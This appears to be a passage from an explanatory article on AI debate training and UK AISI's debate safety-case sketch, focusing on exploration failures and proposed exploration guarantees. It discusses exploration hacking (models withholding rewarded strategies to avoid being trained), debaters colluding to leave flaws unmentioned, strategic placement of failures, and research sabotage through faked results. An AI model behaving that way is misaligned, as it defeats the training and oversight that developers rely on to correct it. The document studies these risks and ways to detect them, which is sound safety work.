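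Without the instruction, training on other subjects was enough to restore correct answers about health. With the instruction, improvement mostly stopped transferring between the two kinds of question, so each improved only to the extent that training included it. The researchers call this generalisation splitting. They suggest that starting by reasoning about the instruction puts the model in a situation where it has not learned to give its better answers. Making the debaters write differently on health questions, by starting with a haiku, did not cause the same splitting, and the researchers do not yet fully understand why.

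A simple model gives the same pattern. Suppose each kind of question has its own probability of a correct answer, which changes only through debates on that kind of question. The learner then improves on each kind at a rate proportional to its share of the training questions. If 14% of the training questions are about health, recovery on health takes about six times as long as on the other 86%. If half are about health, the two take equally long, and the other questions take 1.7 times as long as before. With no health questions in training, health answers never improve.

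The obstacle in this experiment was therefore coverage of questions more than coverage of arguments. The debaters sampled better answers on health questions, and the judges rewarded them, but health questions came up too rarely in training. They made up 50% of test questions but only 14% of training questions, a ratio of 3.6. Raising their training share to 50% reduced the ratio to 1 without making honest answers any more common on a given question at the start.

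A ratio of 3.6 would normally hardly matter, and without the instruction, even leaving out health questions entirely did no harm. Whether a training set covers a type of question therefore depends on how far learning transfers, which can't be determined from a list of the set's subjects. Transfer can also depend on the prompt, since here the same model and questions gave almost complete transfer under one prompt and very little under another. It is therefore risky to assume that a critic's success on easy questions will carry over to hard ones, even if it did in an earlier run.

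Brown and colleagues list several limitations. They used small models and question-answering tasks, which do not fully represent the work debate is meant to oversee. Each experiment induced underperformance in only one way. Generalisation splitting may not be the best explanation. They did not test realistic countermeasures. Changing the mix of questions worked because they knew exactly which questions to add, which a developer would not normally know. Because they induced the underperformance themselves, the experiments give no estimate of how often it would arise on its own.

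### Sampling as one step among five

In a companion post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues describe five stages that must all work for reinforcement learning to remove an undesired behaviour. The table applies them to a critic that always makes vague attacks but should learn to point out double counting.

| Stage | What has to happen | How it can fail without any intent |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Training includes solutions that count something twice | The proposer has stopped making this error |
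| Deviation | The critic sometimes names the error instead of attacking vaguely | It does so only once in a million debates |
| Reward change | Naming the error earns more than a vague attack | The judge prefers a confident tone |
| Update | The algorithm turns the extra reward into a change of policy | The penalty for drift cancels most of the change |
| Generalisation | The critic also names such errors in new solutions | The improvement stays confined to one type of question |

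The exploration premise covers only two of the stages, opportunity and deviation. Even if both hold throughout training, the critic may not learn, because the other three stages depend on the judge, the algorithm and how the model tends to generalise.

Brown and colleagues summarise the reward-change stage as the covariance between reward and the tendency to show the undesired behaviour. For a critic that plays honestly with probability p and gains Δ by doing so, the covariance between honest play and reward is

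p(1 − p)Δ

which is also the growth rate of honest play under the natural gradient. It combines how often the critic deviates with how much the deviation earns. An honest critique with a probability of 0.00073 and a gap of 0.8 has a covariance of about 0.0006. A critique that appears in half of all debates but earns only 0.0023 more has the same covariance. The critic in the first experiment started with a covariance of about 0.074 under the perfect judge and 0.007 under the weakest, so the initial push towards catching lies was ten times weaker.

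The formula treats all questions alike, so it describes an average pressure and does not cover the last stage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, trait selection decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common. Such measurements could help show which stage failed in a particular run.

In the self-play experiment, Brown and colleagues found the failed stage by elimination. The first four stages had worked, which left generalisation, and changing the mix of questions supported this diagnosis. The diagnosis took a long time even though they had specified the undesired behaviour themselves. They also warn that penalising clumsy attempts can make the behaviour subtler instead of rarer, so a fall in visible underperformance does not prove that training has removed it.

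Brown and colleagues define exploration hacking broadly, as undesired behaviour that preserves itself during training, whether or not the model is aware of being trained. They do so because any stage can fail through an ordinary flaw in the training setup. Buhl and colleagues use a narrower definition, which excludes the critic that deferred on health questions because nothing suggests it did so to avoid reinforcement. The narrower definition is more useful for deciding whether a model is strategic, but the broad one may matter more for a convergence argument, since the trained critic will lack any refutation that was never reinforced, whatever the reason.

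### Collusion between debaters

In debate, the two debaters could also avoid a rewarded strategy by both leaving certain flaws unmentioned. Brown and colleagues expect the incentive to do this to come mainly from shared goals, which are more likely when both debaters are copies of one model. Similar models may also coordinate more easily.

The reward rule can strengthen or weaken the debaters' incentive to collude. Irving and colleagues considered but rejected rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could both collect the reward by telling lies that support each other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes such a bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". It could arise if both debaters earn a positive reward when both answers seem good, or if both lose when the debate is inconclusive.

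Zero-sum rewards remove the incentive for such a bargain. In the earlier two-by-two game, a critic that breaks the bargain by refuting a false answer gains 1.6. If the developer instead gave the critic a bonus of more than 1.6 whenever neither debater exposed an error, the critic would receive a higher reward by keeping quiet.

Even if both debaters are copies of one model with the same goals, the update reinforces whatever the winning copy wrote. A critic that accidentally breaks the bargain and wins becomes more likely to do it again. Brown and colleagues therefore expect the outcome in self-play to depend heavily on whether such slips occur, unless improvement fails to transfer. In their experiment, they suspected the debaters of colluding on health questions, but the two agreed less often on those than on the other questions.

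This protection works only if training samples a defection and the judge recognises it. If the critic defects once in a million debates, a run of 32,768 debates, the same size as those in the self-play experiment, has about a 3% chance of containing a defection. In the other runs, the gain of 1.6 has no effect on training, and the rewards are the same as if both copies had overlooked the flaw.

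## The exploration premise in the debate safety-case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a given purpose in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the UK nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers and healthcare providers have since adopted it. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, outlined a safety case for an AI system trained by debate. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence it needs does not exist yet.

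The system is an AI research agent inside an AI company. The company puts the agent in an offline datacentre, sends it a question and lets it work for, say, 12 hours, which would replace one or two weeks of human labour. The agent sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent might sabotage research, for example by faking results. To prevent this, the company trains it by debate and continues the training during deployment. The argument that this is safe has four key claims:

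1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong on at most a small share ε′ of questions.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate in deployment below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

### From a local to a global equilibrium

To support the claim about training, Buhl and colleagues need to show that efficient equilibrium policies exist, that training settled at a local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

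In the debate safety-case sketch, a proof should establish that the policies exist. For prover-estimator debate, the sketch requires that the estimator need only a polynomial factor more computation than the prover. It leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could construct such debaters.

The safety-case sketch proposes diminishing returns from further training and roughly reasonable-looking outputs as evidence of a local equilibrium. Neither observation can rule out a much better strategy that the learner has hardly tried. Suppose a critic earns 0.1 for vague attacks on flawed solutions and 0.9 for naming the flaw, which it does once in a million debates. Doubling that frequency would raise its average reward by 0.0000008. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 10,000 debates has a standard error of 0.003, nearly 4,000 times as large as that gain. The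 reward curve would look as flat as at a global equilibrium. The vague attacks might also look reasonable to a reader who cannot see the flaw.

The curve may never flatten. One commenter on UK AISI's forum version of the sketch expects debaters to keep improving with more reinforcement learning, for example on Elo ratings (scores based on wins and losses, as in chess). A developer would then have to decide how much improvement is enough. Debaters could also keep getting slightly better at familiar arguments without ever trying an important new one.

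The evidence that the local equilibrium is global is much weaker. Buhl and colleagues cite a result showing that an algorithm can compute equilibria of tabular Stackelberg games in linear time. They call this weak evidence because debate is not tabular (it has far too many possible arguments to list). Such an algorithm can look up the payoff of every move, while a debater in training receives payoffs only for the moves it samples, so the result does not address exploration. Buhl and colleagues also warn that a model may have learned things from many examples, and that turning this knowledge into step-by-step arguments might require very large argument trees.

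The debate safety-case sketch then argues that exploration hacking is the main reason training might stop at the wrong equilibrium, but it calls this "mostly a hunch" and leaves the space for evidence blank. It also mentions that training could get stuck at a local minimum, and acknowledges that it has no good evidence against this. Ordinary exploration failures seem at least as serious today, because experiments with small models show that training often misses rare strategies, whereas current models do not pursue exploration hacking on their own. The forum commenter also thinks ordinary exploration could fail, because the debaters have to play well over an exponentially large tree of arguments.

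The argument needs an exploration guarantee to rule out exploration hacking. This guarantee is evidence that the models are not forgoing high reward from unexplored strategies, which would also cover strategies they missed by accident. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain a robust guarantee and call this a major gap. They list six early ideas and expect that new techniques for examining a model's internals will be necessary.

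### Estimating the returns to exploration

One idea is best-of-N sampling from a trusted model, usually a weaker one that the developer believes is not withholding anything. The model writes N critiques of a solution, and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. If that critique reliably scores higher than the trained critic's, the trained critic has missed something. The sampled critique gives a lower bound on what a model should be able to find with more training.

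If none of 10,000 critiques from the trusted model beats the trained critic's, then with 95% confidence the trusted model writes a better one less than 0.03% of the time. The six-choice critique, with a probability of 0.00073, would almost certainly have appeared among them. But debate is meant for systems that can do things trusted models can't, and sampling from a trusted model could miss a refutation beyond its ability, however large N is.

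Choosing the critique with the highest score also favours lucky critiques. If 1,000 equally good critiques receive scores with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, the top one will score about 0.32 above the average by chance. Scoring the winner again with fresh votes removes this error, but the critique may still have won because it is better at misleading the judge.

Searching this way on every question would take a lot of resources. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of research problems from August 2025, suggests spreading the effort by training a second model to predict the returns to exploration. This model could show which types of question deserve a closer search. It is less suitable for proving that no strategies remain undiscovered, because its training data contain only strategies that somebody found.

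Suppose 40 of 100 training runs miss a strategy worth 0.8, and longer training finds it in only 10 of those 40. The average return to exploration measured from these runs is 0.08, but the true average is 0.32, so even a predictor that fits the data perfectly would be wrong by a factor of four. Researchers could add runs in which they had hidden a strategy themselves, but this helps only if the hidden strategies resemble the ones that training misses naturally.

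### Evidence from the model's internals

Sampling is a poor way to measure very rare behaviour. To show with 95% confidence that a critic names a particular flaw less than once in a billion debates, a developer would need about three billion debates in which the critic never names it. Analysing the network might give an estimate without sampling. Buhl and colleagues suggest formal heuristic explanations, which are mathematical accounts of a network's behaviour that fall short of proof. These might show whether training stopped because it had reached equilibrium or because exploration had failed.

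For example, an explanation might show that the critic internally represents that 120 is counted twice, even as it writes a vague attack. The developer would then know that the critic had detected the error but was suppressing or avoiding the refutation. The explanation has to cover enough of the network to rule out other accounts of the critic's behavior. UK AISI's alignment team wrote in its May 2025 research agenda that it is unclear whether interpretability will scale this far. Even a complete explanation of the current critic might not reveal a refutation that depends on skills the critic hasn't learned yet.

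Another idea draws on singular learning theory, which relates what a network has learned to the geometry of its loss around the trained weights. The analysis would look for additional training data with an unusually large effect on reward. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes a related test that changes the weights in certain natural directions and checks whether the apparently converged performance persists.

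Small changes can easily miss a rare strategy. In the sigmoid model used earlier, suppose that naming the flaw has a probability of one in a million and earns 0.8 more than the alternative. Raising its log-odds by 0.1 increases the average reward by less than one ten-millionth. Raising its probability to one-half would take a log-odds change of about 14, which is far too large to count as small. The strategy's low probability therefore makes it hard to detect with this analysis, just as it makes the gradient tiny. The method would be more useful if one direction in the weights controlled a general habit, such as checking specific numbers, because a change in that direction could reveal many refutations at once. Pfau said that researchers were still "pretty far" from training algorithms that provably avoid exploration hacking.

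Pfau also proposed treating the problem as "eliciting bad contexts", or searching for inputs on which a model would behave differently. Suppose a critic names the flaw in 60% of cases when a prompt asks for arithmetic errors, but almost never in a debate. The critic clearly has the necessary ability. Finding such a prompt proves that there is a gap between what the critic can do and what it does in debate, but an unsuccessful search is little evidence against a gap unless the search was thorough. Pfau thinks an efficient search would probably need access to the model's internals.

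### Testing with model organisms and frozen opponents

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a flaw so they can test ways of detecting or removing it. Buhl and colleagues would use such models to argue that exploration hacking is unlikely, for example because methods that force exploration reliably defeat it. If a method worked on 20 out of 20 model organisms, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate on models of the same kind is below 14%.

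This bound applies to a real system only if that system resembles the artificial ones. A critic that researchers trained to defer on health questions may be much easier to correct than one that learned on its own to withhold certain arguments. To test for accidental gaps, researchers would also need models in which a useful strategy is merely rare.

The last of the six ideas is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward does not fall significantly, Buhl and colleagues count this as evidence that the prover was not exploration hacking. In a version with a proposer and a critic, suppose the frozen proposer's flawed solutions earn 0.9 against vague attacks. If the retrained critic learns to name the flaws, the proposer's reward falls to 0.1, which proves that the original pair was not at equilibrium. If the reward stays at 0.9, either the critic has no better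 reply or the retraining did not find one.

Whether retraining finds a flaw depends heavily on which debater is retrained. In a run of 32,768 debates, a critic that names the flaw once in a million debates will probably never name it, while a different model that names it once in 10,000 has a 96% chance of naming it at least once. A developer should therefore try several models with different training histories, not just continue training the same critic.

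The test also examines only one side of the equilibrium. Suppose a proposer always declines to answer and earns a reward of 0.1 whatever the critic does. Retraining the critic cannot lower that reward, so the proposer passes the test. But it could earn 0.8 by giving correct solutions. To find this gap, the developer would have to freeze the critic and retrain the proposer.

### Demonstrations and planted flaws

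A developer can also supply missing strategies directly, for example by fine-tuning the critic on demonstrations of good refutations before debate training. If this raised the critic's probability of naming a flaw from one in a million to 1% per rollout, the chance that it would name the flaw at least once in a group of 16 rollouts would rise from 0.0016% to about 15%. Reinforcement learning could then make naming the flaw more common, provided the judge rewards it.

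Demonstrations can also test for missed strategies. The developer could run the same debate training on two copies of the model, one with demonstrations and one without, then compare how well the two critics do against the same frozen proposers. If the critic trained with demonstrations consistently gets more reward, the other has missed a strategy that would have raised its reward by at least the difference.

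However, people can demonstrate only refutations that they or their tools can find, and debate is intended for questions where they often can't find them. A critic might still learn a general skill, such as testing a claim on a small case, from easier examples and apply it to harder questions. In the experiments described earlier, this transfer ranged from strong to nearly absent, even for the same model under different prompts.

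Planted flaws are deliberate errors that a developer inserts into correct solutions. They keep giving the critic something to find after the proposer has stopped making such errors. They also let the developer measure the critic without relying on the judge, because the developer knows where each error is. If the critic finds 300 out of 300 planted flaws, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of flaws of that kind. Some solutions should have no planted flaw, since a critic that objects to everything would otherwise look better than it is.

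The proposer's own errors may differ from the planted ones, especially after training against this critic. Suppose 90% of them resemble the planted errors, and the critic catches 99% of these but only 20% of the rest. It would then catch about 91% overall. If the proposer learns to make only the unfamiliar errors, that figure falls to 20%. KataGo's developers had this problem when they trained it on positions from one known attack, but variants of the attack still worked. A developer would have to keep adding new kinds of flaw, preferably from people or models that did not help train the critic.

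### Effects on the error rate and deployment

If training missed an important strategy, the claimed limit ε′ on the error rate does not follow, because it applies only at an approximate global equilibrium. Suppose the agent has a 1% error rate on 98% of questions. On the other 2%, the critic never finds the refutations, and the agent has learned to give false answers. The total error rate is then about 3%.

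Training during deployment would not necessarily correct this. Buhl and colleagues would subject every answer and action to debate and regularly retrain the models on the same rewards. Retraining protects against changes in the questions, but it can correct only errors that are exposed in the debates. With 10,000 debates a day, 200 would concern the affected type. If the critic finds the refutation with probability 0.00073, it should produce the first example in about a week. If the probability is one in a million, the expected wait is 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, and training keeps rewarding the false answers during that time.

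Buhl and colleagues state the limit on total harm over T decisions as being of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ρ is the most harm a single decision can do and k is the delay before retraining. Per decision, this is ρ(k/√T + ε′). With k = 100, the term k/√T is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million, but ε′ does not shrink. The benefit of a longer deployment therefore stops at the error rate that debate training left behind.

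The low-stakes assumption is that a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. In the sketch, sabotaging a research project takes Z bad actions within one run of the datacentre. Suppose a run has 200 actions and Z is 10. If errors occur independently at a rate ε of 1%, the chance of ten or more errors is about 1 in 25,000. At 3%, it is about 1 in 12. A modest underestimate of ε can therefore undermine the claim that the setting is low-stakes.

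Errors from a missed strategy are also unlikely to be independent. If the critic cannot refute a certain kind of statistical mistake, a project that uses the same statistical method ten times could contain that mistake ten times. UK AISI's research agenda describes a worse case, in which an advanced model strategically controls where its failures occur. Buhl and colleagues partly allow for this by assuming that every remaining error has the worst possible consequences, but that does not help if the estimated number of errors is wrong.

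The company would also check each finished paper in n separate debates and use it only if it passes all of them. If each debate independently missed a false claim 10% of the time, five debates would all miss it once in 100,000 cases. But the extra debates would add nothing if all five missed the claim because the same refutation went untried. The checking model therefore needs its own exploration guarantee, which Buhl and colleagues require.

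### A clearer target than scheming

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the gap but see an advantage in stating the problem this way. Scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals, is hard to define and so hard to test for. An exploration guarantee concerns something measurable, the reward a model could still gain under a known objective. In the forum discussion of UK AISI's post, one of the sketch's authors applies this to collusion. A debater that deliberately leaves a flaw unmentioned could earn more by pointing it out, so evidence that no such gains remain is also evidence against collusion.

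The commenter who raised the problem of ordinary exploration objects that the argument shifts most of the difficulty to the guarantee. A model might know a password that a judge could easily check but that random exploration would never find. To guarantee that training would draw out such a secret, a developer would need a way to make the model reveal any knowledge people can verify. The commenter thinks this might be almost as hard as alignment.

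The objection is strong against a guarantee that covers every question, but the sketch requires only a weaker one. It assumes a system that is not extremely superhuman, and an approximate equilibrium allows small average gains from switching strategies. A secret that matters on one question in a million would barely change that average. The password example becomes a serious problem if hard-to-find knowledge affects many research questions, or if the model can concentrate its errors where they do the most harm. A well-defined target is therefore an improvement, but it does not make the guarantee easy to obtain.

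Buhl and colleagues note that with a bad reward function, more exploration does not necessarily lead to better outcomes. Suppose an honest critique earns 0.7 and a misleading one that the critic has not tried earns 0.9. A complete search would find the misleading critique, and the exploration guarantee would hold even though the critic had learned to mislead the judge. Another forum commenter doubts that two superhuman debaters would converge to honesty instead of competing to manipulate the judge. A co-author of the sketch replies that this is uncertain, but that debates that examine one subclaim at a time should favour honesty, because a single inconsistency can lose the debate.

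### Research since the sketch

UK AISI's research agenda, published in the same month as the sketch, says the team needs some reason to believe that converged training implies an equilibrium. It notes that learning theory can guarantee near-optimal results only under convexity, a condition on the shape of the loss that neural networks do not meet. In the discussion below the agenda, a team member wrote that the exercise had made exploration hacking look like a larger fraction of the problem than before, and found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable.

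In July 2025 UK AISI and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research. In the project's list of reinforcement learning problems, UK AISI asks for model organisms of exploration hacking and tests of best-of-N sampling, exploration predictors and frozen opponents. It also asks whether changes to the training objective, such as a bonus for varied outputs or a penalty for drift, could prevent exploration hacking without making training much less efficient. The bonus might keep rare refutations from disappearing, but in open-ended text much of the added variety could be useless rewording.

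UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a companion list, includes questions about ordinary exploration and convergence: whether theory can detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum, and whether some learning rate guarantees that debate training reaches an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. The right learning rate might prevent some instability, but it would not make the critic sample a refutation it never writes. Other questions are about how to maintain the error rate ε during deployment and how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases.

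The first round drew more than 800 applications. In February 2026, UK AISI announced 60 grants and total funding of £27 million in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Of the three projects it described in detail, the closest to the exploration premise is by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. They are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict which solution training settles on. This could help explain why a run ended where it did, though predicting the outcome of debate training would also require a model of the opponent. A later notice, *The Alignment Project*, says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026 but that the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

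Criticism in 2026 also came from specialists in conventional safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI focus too much on the decision to deploy, whereas established practice builds the case from early design until the system is retired. They include the debate sketch in their literature survey but do not discuss its exploration premise. Their objection applies less to the sketch than to most safety cases, because the sketch's main argument is about training. Building the case from early on still matters for exploration, because some of the evidence is available only during training. Unless the developer saves rollouts and checkpoints, nobody can later determine how often the critic named real flaws halfway through a run, or when it stopped naming them.

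Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the sketch, later helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theoretical and experimental alignment research and has Irving as its chief scientist (Reed, 2026). The founders write that debate is "useless" if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them, and they hope to combine learning theory and game theory to find out which equilibria are reachable. They plan to prove guarantees under certain assumptions about training, and to use experiments to bring actual training as close as possible to those assumptions. They do not aim to prove convergence for neural networks.
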